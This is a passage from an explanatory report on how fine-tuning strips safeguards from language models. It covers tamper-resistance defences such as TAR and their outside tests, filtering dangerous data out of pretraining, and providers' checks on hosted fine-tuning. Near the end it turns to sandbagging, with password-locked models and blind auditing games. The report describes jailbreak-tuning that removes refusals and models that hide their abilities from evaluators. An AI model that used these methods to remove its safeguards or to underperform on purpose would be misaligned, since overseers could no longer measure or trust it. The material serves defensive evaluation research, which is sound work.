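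The main TAR experiments were on dangerous knowledge. The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacked the resulting model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, and tested it with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on these questions.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Ordinary knowledge, undefended → TAR |
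|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the same attacks, models with four other defences scored between 61% and 66% on biosecurity, so TAR looked like a large advance. But TAR also lowered scores on ordinary knowledge by 10.6 points on average, while none of the other four defences lowered them by more than 2.3 points in any subject.

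TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. In a smaller test with five attacks, jailbreak prompts (written to get around refusals) succeeded 63.9% of the time against the tampered TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the tampered ordinary Llama. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge safeguard held up less well against LoRA and some training settings unlike those in the simulated attacks.

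### Outside tests of the same defences

Several researchers from the 2023 study of harmless fine-tuning then tested two such defences. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the models that the defences' developers had published, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the defences could withstand.

One defence, RepNoise, trains a model until its internal states for harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reran this test with the developers' code, changing it only to shuffle the training examples, which it had always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times. The published result fell within the range they found, but in two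 of the three settings the worst run left the model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2.

The other defence was TAR, in the version that restricts biological knowledge. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on it. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and one had raised the model's score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

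Repeated testing matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working and attempts are independent, a developer who tests the defence once has a 70% chance of seeing it hold, while an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of breaking it. Averaging over different attacks can also mislead. Suppose a model scores 28% on the hazardous questions after 24 of 26 attacks and 65% after the other two. The 31% average makes the defence look successful, but an attacker can use one of the two attacks that worked.

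Qi and colleagues found other reasons for the gap between the original tests and their own. Their attacks were more reliable with a widely used training library than with the developers' custom code. Small changes to the training schedule also made a large difference. They suspect that TAR's protection came partly from disrupting the first few steps of fine-tuning. If so, TAR would do much less to stop an attack that gets past those steps.

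The way testers ask questions can also hide what a model knows. The first published TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format, so it seemed to know nothing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and had people and GPT-4o separately read the full answers, the score rose above 45%. The TAR team had meanwhile found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities accidentally included biology text, and it released a corrected model that no longer had this weakness.

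The corrected model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school-level maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. It also carried out general harmful requests more often, 32% of the time on one test (up from 22%) and 19% on another (up from 4%). The original tests missed these side effects because they measured ordinary ability mainly with multiple-choice questions. The TAR model that Che and colleagues tested could barely write fluently either.

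Developers' own tests can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the developers are careful. When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke early versions of TAR, they added them to their collection of test attacks and then improved the method. This was sensible, but it means that the finished defence is partly fitted to its own test. Outside testers start with attacks that the developers had no chance to defend against.

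According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best result that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps. These figures are not directly comparable because a step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. But some of the claims were also in steps. Qi and colleagues cite a claim of 5,000 steps for TAR, and the current version of the TAR paper claims only hundreds.

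Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly what such defences withstand, and do not conclude that the defences are worthless. Makers of safes already state such limits. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is unbreakable. A model's rating could likewise name the kinds of tampering and the amount of effort its safeguards have withstood.

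### TamperBench: the same attacks for every model

Developers of defences have mostly chosen their own attacks, data and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* applied the same procedure to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences against tampering, including TAR.

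The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal states without changing the weights. For every pair of model and attack, the team used an automatic search to try 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 attempts. The team then kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

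The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how compliant, specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. They averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the harmful kinds of tampering, so their high scores do not depend on one unusually effective attack.

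Vague or unconvincing answers also lower the score, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that a model carried out 74% of the requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct was already unsafe before anyone tampered with it, with a score of 0.64.

#### What the capability limit does

The 10% limit excludes versions too damaged to be useful, as does the condition on U(m) in the worst-case formula. Without the limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B selected one whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%.

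The limit is fairly imprecise. The team used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a model that scores 45%, and the limit allows such a model to drop by at most 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after tampering removes some of the noise, but a few of the selected versions may have lost somewhat more ability than the limit permits. The team also reports that when MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions usually did too. This supports using MMLU-Pro as a warning sign, but a version within the limit may still have lost other skills.

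The limit is also relative to each model's starting point, which makes heavily damaged defended models look better than they are. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Part of the drop came from answers that didn't follow the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

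#### Seven defences on three models

*TamperBench* then applied seven published defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings from the original papers. No defence both withstood the full set of attacks and kept the model useful. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. Another two reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from around 40% to below 10%, and the tampered models were still harmful. The February 2026 version of the paper named Triplet as a leading defence, but the current version drops this claim and finds that defences largely fail.

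The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short fine-tuning run on mostly harmless data. A defence called Booster, after the team adjusted its settings, cut the attacked Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. TAR cut the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, models protected by any version of either defence scored 0.82 or higher. Such defences may therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith on data containing a few bad examples, even though they would hardly slow a determined attacker.

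#### A second benchmark, and what neither covers

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested eleven models every 100 steps during an attack, since a model whose safeguards last 400 steps is harder to misuse than one whose safeguards fail after 50. At each point they multiplied a safety score (the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong) by a capability score, then summed the products over the whole attack. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145. An undefended Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 0.316, and the best of the three defences tested scored 0.321. With 100 questions per benchmark, the difference between those two scores is not meaningful.

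TAR's average safety score was 0.917, so the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, while guessing would have gotten about 25% right. The model apparently often failed to give a usable answer, and its capability score of 0.144 also suggests this. Its high safety score thus reflects general damage to the model as much as missing knowledge.

Both benchmarks mainly cover small models. TamperBench includes a few additional attacks on larger ones, though none near the size of Kimi K3, and found them no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one kind of fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks score only text, so they show that a tampered model will write harmful answers but not how well it would carry out a harmful task with tools.

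Safeguards built against fine-tuning can also fail without any training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning easily revives knowledge that a safeguard has only suppressed. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data and more training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without most of the material related to biological threats.

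The filter worked in two stages. A quick search first flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. More than 91% of documents contained fewer and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. To build the list, the team used a language model to propose terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on relevant subjects, then narrowed them down. The whole procedure, including building the list and the classifier, took 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

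The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were irrelevant. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat stand-in questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
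| The same subject, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would earn about 25% on the first two tests. The filtered model scored at that level when it couldn't compare the options and somewhat higher when it could. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some of the remaining score may still come from clues in the options.

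They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the internal states behind harmful answers.

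Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but it is inexpensive. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the attack cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that computing power may not be the main obstacle. The papers and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

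Filtering also protects against only some kinds of harm. Other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and the resulting models did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be rude or willing to help with a bad request. If they are right, filtering would do little to stop an agent from deleting someone's files or sending abusive messages, since any capable agent can do both.

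### When the agent can look it up

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered them once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, even though filtering had kept them from memorising the information.

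The filtered models could still use abstracts supplied to them, which is a serious limitation for agents with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

How much harm this allows is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give an agent a search tool can also search directly, so the agent may add little. But an agent can read far more than a person and combine what it finds. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model ignorant of a subject would search it badly, as a layperson would compared with an expert. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The 1,000 questions don't settle this, because each came with the passage containing the answer, while a real search agent would first have to find and recognise that passage.

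The same property could be useful in a proprietary model. A provider could train the model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users.

### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered the training data of gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect, they compared gpt-oss with the proprietary o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests but was trained on roughly twice as much biology data. After they used the same training to remove both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology, so cutting the biology data seemed to have had little effect.

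The most obvious difference from *Deep Ignorance* is how much material remained after filtering. If a fact appears in 100 training documents, removing half leaves 50, which may be enough for the model to learn it, while a filter that catches 98% leaves only two. OpenAI's hazard filters may have been stricter than its cut in general biology data, but the comparison with o4-mini mainly tests the effect of that cut.

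The studies also used different comparisons and questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in the same way except for the filtering, while OpenAI compared two separate products, and other differences in their training could have hidden an effect of the missing data. Many of OpenAI's tests require a model to find mistakes in laboratory work or reason about methods, and a strong reasoning model can do some of this with general knowledge of biology. The *Deep Ignorance* questions depend more on specific facts.

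Model size could also matter, because a larger model may learn a fact from fewer examples or work it out from harmless material. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on how developers carry it out. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation the filtering took, which makes a proper comparison difficult.

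Wallace and colleagues find their result partly encouraging because, if twice as much biology data gave o4-mini no clear advantage, an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology text may not quickly gain much either. That seems plausible for general biology text, but the result provides little evidence about the rare, specific documents that a hazard filter is supposed to catch.

### The dispute over the Deep Ignorance result

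The figure of 10,000 steps comes from the developers' own tests, as the early figures for TAR did. In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged that figure with tests on the published *Deep Ignorance* models. The paper argues that a model's resistance depends on how its answers respond to small changes in its weights, as well as on what it has learned. Two models can give identical answers and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

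A one-weight example shows how this can happen. Suppose one model computes 2 × x, where the 2 is a weight that training can change, and another computes 0.1 × u × x, where the 0.1 is fixed and u is a trainable weight with the value 20. Both give the same answer for every x. Suppose a training step would raise the first model's weight by 0.5. The second model's output is only a tenth as sensitive to u, so the same step raises u by 0.05. The fixed factor shrinks this change again, so the multiplier of x grows by only 0.005, and the second model learns a hundred times more slowly than the first.

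The paper reports that a change of this general kind, in how the weights represent the same model, took little effort and made the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model appear as tamper-resistant as the filtered one. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers account for this effect.

This is a strong objection to counting steps under a fixed attack, because slow learning can look like missing knowledge. It leaves other findings in place, including that the filtered models knew less about the subject before any attack. Showing that an unfiltered model can appear resistant also doesn't establish how much effort an attacker would need to teach a filtered model what it lacks. To find out, testers would have to tune the attack separately for each model, as TamperBench did, but that benchmark deliberately focused on refusals and left filtering for later.

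Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering in *DETER*. They filtered the data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to become worse at predicting the unwanted material, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to reach the unfiltered model's level. Measuring resistance by the amount of fine-tuning text is open to the same objection as measuring it by the number of steps, so this result needs a similar check.

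*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the useful text around them. The method became more effective as models grew, but the largest models tested had only about 7 billion parameters. The paper warns that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful supplied in the prompt. The forum post on tamper resistance says its author knew of no rigorous study of how the difficulty of undoing any safeguard changes with model size.

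## Fine-tuning proprietary models through the provider

Several providers let customers fine-tune their proprietary models, so they need to protect those models during and after fine-tuning as well as before it. They can do this because, as *TamperBench* points out, they control the whole process. But once other people have a model's weights, its safeguards have to survive fine-tuning without the developer's help.

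### From training file to finished model

A company that wants a model to sort complaints by department can write example complaints, label each with the correct department, and upload them in a file. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The examples can include tool calls, so customers can train agents in the same way.

The provider may screen the training file before fine-tuning starts. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes its checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's software looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible.

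Next, the provider trains the model, often by adjusting a LoRA adapter. Microsoft uses LoRA for its hosted models, and so does Google, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

Customers can often choose the training method as well. On Google Cloud, they can train Gemini with reinforcement learning by supplying prompts and a way to score its answers from −1 to 1. Google also offers preference tuning, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

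After training, the provider may test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI checks 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and also refuses to deploy it if harmful answers are too common. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds.

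The provider hosts a fine-tuned model that passes its checks. OpenAI gives the customer a model ID to use in API requests. Google sets up an endpoint, an address for requests, in the customer's cloud project and charges 1.5 times the price of the original model. Both companies keep the trained weights.

### Which proprietary models customers can fine-tune

As far as the providers' documents show, customers in late 2026 can fine-tune some older or smaller proprietary models, but not GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any current Claude model. Google Cloud lists the models it most recently made available for fine-tuning in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for hosted models, and lists the available models in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

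| Provider | Proprietary language models | Methods | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models; o4-mini | Supervised; reinforcement learning for o4-mini only | Active existing customers only |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 models; GPT-5 | Supervised for GPT-4.1; reinforcement learning for GPT-5 | Restricted access for GPT-5 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Supervised; reinforcement learning for 3.5 Flash | No Gemini 4 models |
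| AWS | Amazon's Nova models | Supervised | No current Claude models |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, along with their fine-tuned versions, so versions trained just before the deadline will be usable for only about a week.

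Microsoft will offer the same models for longer than OpenAI. It will allow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027 and will serve fine-tuned versions until October 14. In May 2026 it also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to what it calls "gated" general availability. An evaluator who checked only OpenAI's platform would miss both options.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was the only Claude model AWS listed for fine-tuning, and AWS offered this in only one region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model reached end of life there on September 10, 2026. This appears to leave Bedrock customers with no Claude model to fine-tune.

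### Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models

Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers who don't want to manage the hardware. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (AWS, March 2026) covers models from 1.5 billion weights up to gpt-oss-120b. AWS had added reinforcement fine-tuning of gpt-oss and Qwen models to Bedrock in February. Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning of models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

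A host can screen the data and refuse a job, but the customer can download the same model and train it elsewhere. The host's checks may still catch accidents and discourage casual misuse.

The host can also stop offering a model. AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for a model once it has "Legacy" status, the stage before retirement. By October 2026, every Llama model on AWS's fine-tuning list was either Legacy or retired. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still fine-tune those models.

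Some services let customers download the finished adapter and others don't, so a researcher who plans to publish one should check the terms before training. If the host of an open-weight model keeps the adapter, the researcher can train a similar one elsewhere from the same data. With a proprietary model, this is possible only if another company also hosts it.

### How providers can protect the safeguards

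Researchers have used providers' hosted fine-tuning services to weaken models' refusals. *Jailbreak-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with requests for help with cyberattacks and other crimes. The paper recommends treating the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of an equally capable harmful version. That is a sensible assumption when planning a safety test, but the two kinds of release differ in that a provider can still find and shut down a harmful version on its own servers.

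#### Refusing data

Screening can easily block openly harmful training data, but it isn't enough by itself. Hahm and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash agents completed a larger number of harmful tasks after fine-tuning on harmless data, which may contain nothing for a filter to detect.

Strict screening can also block harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but safety researchers are more likely than most customers to need data about harmful requests, even when they want to teach a model to refuse them.

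#### Changing the training

The provider can add examples of refusals to the customer's data or limit how much training changes the model. It is also well placed to use SafeLoRA, because it has both sets of weights the method requires or can ask the developer for them. It can also put Hahm and colleagues' protective prefix before each answer, which the researchers couldn't do with proprietary models.

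Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* states that the company's technique preserved the model's low risk of harmful outputs. *Jailbreak-Tuning*'s results for Anthropic suggest that this protection has limits against a determined customer.

Adding refusals can also make a model worse at the customer's task, so the provider needs to check that the task still works. For example, Sun and colleagues' small Qwen model largely stopped calling tools after refusals were added.

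#### Testing the result

A test after training can catch harm that data screening misses, if it covers the right behaviour. OpenAI's 13 test categories mostly concern what a model writes, and none directly covers an agent that deletes system files or sends a confidential document to the wrong person. An agent could pass all 13 and still be more likely to take such actions than before fine-tuning. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their intended use.

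Results near a pass mark also depend on chance. OpenAI's guide doesn't give its numbers, but suppose a provider tests 100 answers in a category and allows at most five failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 62% of the time, and two independent tests of it would disagree about 47% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time. If the provider tested more answers with the same 5% limit, the 8% model would pass less often, but the 5% model would still pass about half the time.

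A provider's safety checks can change. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model trained on an old dataset with the same settings failed after an earlier one had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Researchers who report that a model passed should therefore give the date of the check.

#### Watching use and withdrawing the model

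Monitoring can reveal misuse that appears only after deployment. Google Cloud runs automatic classifiers on its generative AI services in general. If they flag suspicious activity, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days, have staff review them and ask the customer for an explanation. Customers can lose access for serious or repeated abuse.

Google's prompt logging has gaps. Customers with a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default. A company that builds a product on a fine-tuned model may also have thousands of users, and Google might not know which of them broke the rules. According to Google Cloud, such companies have been able to attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests since November 2026, so that Google can respond to one person's abuse without cutting off the whole project.

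The strongest measure a provider can take is to withdraw the fine-tuned version, which doesn't affect the original model. This works only if the provider learns about the problem, and it can't undo harm that has already happened.

### The two routes compared

| | Hosted fine-tuning of a proprietary model | Fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the training data? | The customer and the provider's systems | The person who trains the model, plus any company whose hardware that person rents |
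| Who can test the result? | The provider, and anyone to whom the customer gives access, through the API | The person who trains it, and anyone else if the weights are public, including its internal states |
| Who can stop its use? | The provider or the customer | The person who trains it, but nobody once copies have spread |
| What can a researcher publish? | The data, settings, outputs and scores | All of these and, if the licence allows, the trained weights or adapter |
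| What can others repeat? | The training, while the provider offers the original model and accepts the data | The training, and the tests on exactly the same weights, as long as someone keeps a copy |

Providers can limit what they see and keep when they check fine-tuned models. Microsoft runs its checks in a private workspace for each customer and stores only the verdict on the finished model, not the training data or the details of the test. This protects confidential data but prevents anyone from later examining the test behind a verdict.

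Experiments that rely on hosted fine-tuning are particularly hard to reproduce. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini and its fine-tuned versions, after which nobody will be able to repeat Hahm and colleagues' experiment with that model through OpenAI's API. Researchers will still be able to repeat the experiments with Llama, GLM and Qwen because copies of the original weights exist outside any one company.

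Hosted fine-tuning lets a researcher study a dangerous change to a model without releasing a dangerous model to the public. A researcher who fine-tunes an open-weight model can also keep the result private, but has to secure it, and other people can make a similar model from the same public weights.

### What an evaluator needs to test

If customers can fine-tune a proprietary model, a safety test of the original version is not enough. The evaluator needs to test fine-tuned versions as well, but only those that customers can actually get. The worst case is

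W_hosted(M) = the highest H(m) among the versions m that the service will train and deploy within the attacker's budget

As before, H(m) is the harm score of version m, and the limit on lost usefulness still applies. The evaluator should measure H through the API with the provider's filters on, because customers can't remove them.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator submits 40 training jobs, some harmless and some designed to weaken refusals. Screening rejects 24, a test after training blocks six, and ten models reach deployment. The original model has a harm score of 4 out of 100. The ten deployed models average 9, but one scores 35. The evaluator should report 35 as a lower bound on the worst case, along with the number of jobs stopped at each stage. An average over all 40 jobs, with the 30 stopped jobs counted as zero, would be about 2 and make the service look safer than the original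 model.

The evaluator should report results for harmless fine-tuning jobs separately, since most customers don't want to weaken the model's safeguards. These jobs should include demonstrations of agent tasks, and the evaluator should train on each dataset several times and test the resulting models in a harness with tools. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need separate tests because they can affect refusals differently. If two companies host the same model, the evaluator has to test both services because their checks may differ.

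A test of a provider's fine-tuning safeguards works best with the provider's agreement. Jobs designed to weaken refusals may break the provider's rules, and an account suspension halfway through would leave the results incomplete. The provider can also supply information that ordinary customers don't get, such as its pass marks and which component blocked a request. But testers should run some of the jobs through an ordinary account, with permission, to check that customers face the same safeguards.

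A provider may offer more than one version of a model that customers can't fine-tune. Google Cloud offers "cyber permissive" versions of Gemini 4 to approved customers for defensive security work. Testing the standard Gemini 4 doesn't establish how those versions behave, regardless of whether they differ from it in their weights, their filters or both.

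## What outsiders can test and change when they hold the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to a model's weights makes outside audits much more thorough. When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, mostly sent prompts and read the answers. Such tests can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none, however many prompts auditors send. The results also depend on what the auditors think to ask, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

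### What each kind of access allows

With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on open models and then trying the prompts on the proprietary ones.

An auditor can also read internal states. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Someone who only asks questions may get answers that look fair, but can't rule out that other questions would get biased ones. If probes failed to predict from the model's internal state whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics, though not proof, since a better probe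 might succeed.

| What the auditor wants to do | Ordinary API | Secure access on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights | The developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for failures by calculation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read and alter internal states | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model | Only if the provider offers it | Yes | Yes | No |
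| Check training data and methods | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep a copy of the model | No | No | Yes | No |

The second and third columns differ only in the last row. This supports the main reply to the case for open weights, which is that auditors can run the calculations they need without possessing the model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to arrange this. A developer could offer an API that runs the auditor's programs on the real model, perhaps after the auditor has developed them on a mock version. It could also invite auditors to its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality terms and independence rules, which financial auditors already work under, would reduce the risk of leaks.

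A secure API is hard to design because some harmless-looking results reveal the weights. An auditor who learns the value going into a connection and the value after the model has multiplied it by the weight can divide the second by the first to get the weight. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone rules on the objections. Access through the API also depends on the developer's consent unless the law requires it, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access when they can.

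*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it lets auditors test the actual system, works for every kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is a good argument for auditing products through their ordinary API, filters included, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something.

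### Fine-tuning a model to reveal what it can do

A model can fail a test of a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability, because the tester used a poor prompt, or because it is concealing what it can do, which is called "sandbagging". To find out whether fine-tuning separates these cases, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An auditor without the password would see only the weak performance, while the researchers could use the password to measure how much ability each model was hiding.

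They then fine-tuned the models without using the password. A useful measure of success is the share of the hidden ability that comes back:

recovery = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 56% after fine-tuning (invented numbers), recovery is 36/40, or 90%.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, training on a single good example often recovered most of the locked ability. A multiple-choice test needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked them with different passwords. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases where they had no good examples but could grade the model's own attempts. It did badly in maths when the locked model imitated a model that almost never got the right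 answer, because there were then almost no correct attempts to reward.

Lower-quality examples from a weaker model improved the locked models but often left them far below their real ability. This could become a problem when a model's knowledge exceeds its auditors', because the auditors couldn't write good enough examples.

A password is also a simple lock, and a model that hides an ability for some other reason might be harder to unlock. In a small experiment with models trained from scratch, those locked from the beginning did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as much data as those locked by later fine-tuning.

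If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it a new ability or uncovered one it already had. One example can't teach much programming, but thousands might. An auditor who wants to accuse a model of sandbagging needs to know which happened. An evaluator estimating the worst case W(M) doesn't, since an attacker benefits either way.

Supervised fine-tuning was still the most widely adopted method for recovering hidden abilities in late 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Researchers can now get similar results by editing a model's internal states. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set one component of a locked model's internal state close to the value it has when the model answers honestly.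 This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. A setting derived from school science questions also released withheld knowledge about hazardous subjects, so the lock apparently didn't depend on the subject, though it did depend on how the researchers had made the model underperform.

Such methods help explain how a lock works, but add little to what auditors can do. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), which presents related techniques, points out that they require the weights, and anyone with the weights can already fine-tune the model.

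### A blind test of auditing methods

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models were locked, but real auditors would not, and they would also have to avoid wrongly flagging models that hide nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditing under these conditions with two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, and then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune the models.

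In the first stage, the auditors classified one model out of five correctly. The builders had trained one of the sandbagging models to copy a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. They had also given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. One of the honest models was a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they found its ordinary errors suspicious.

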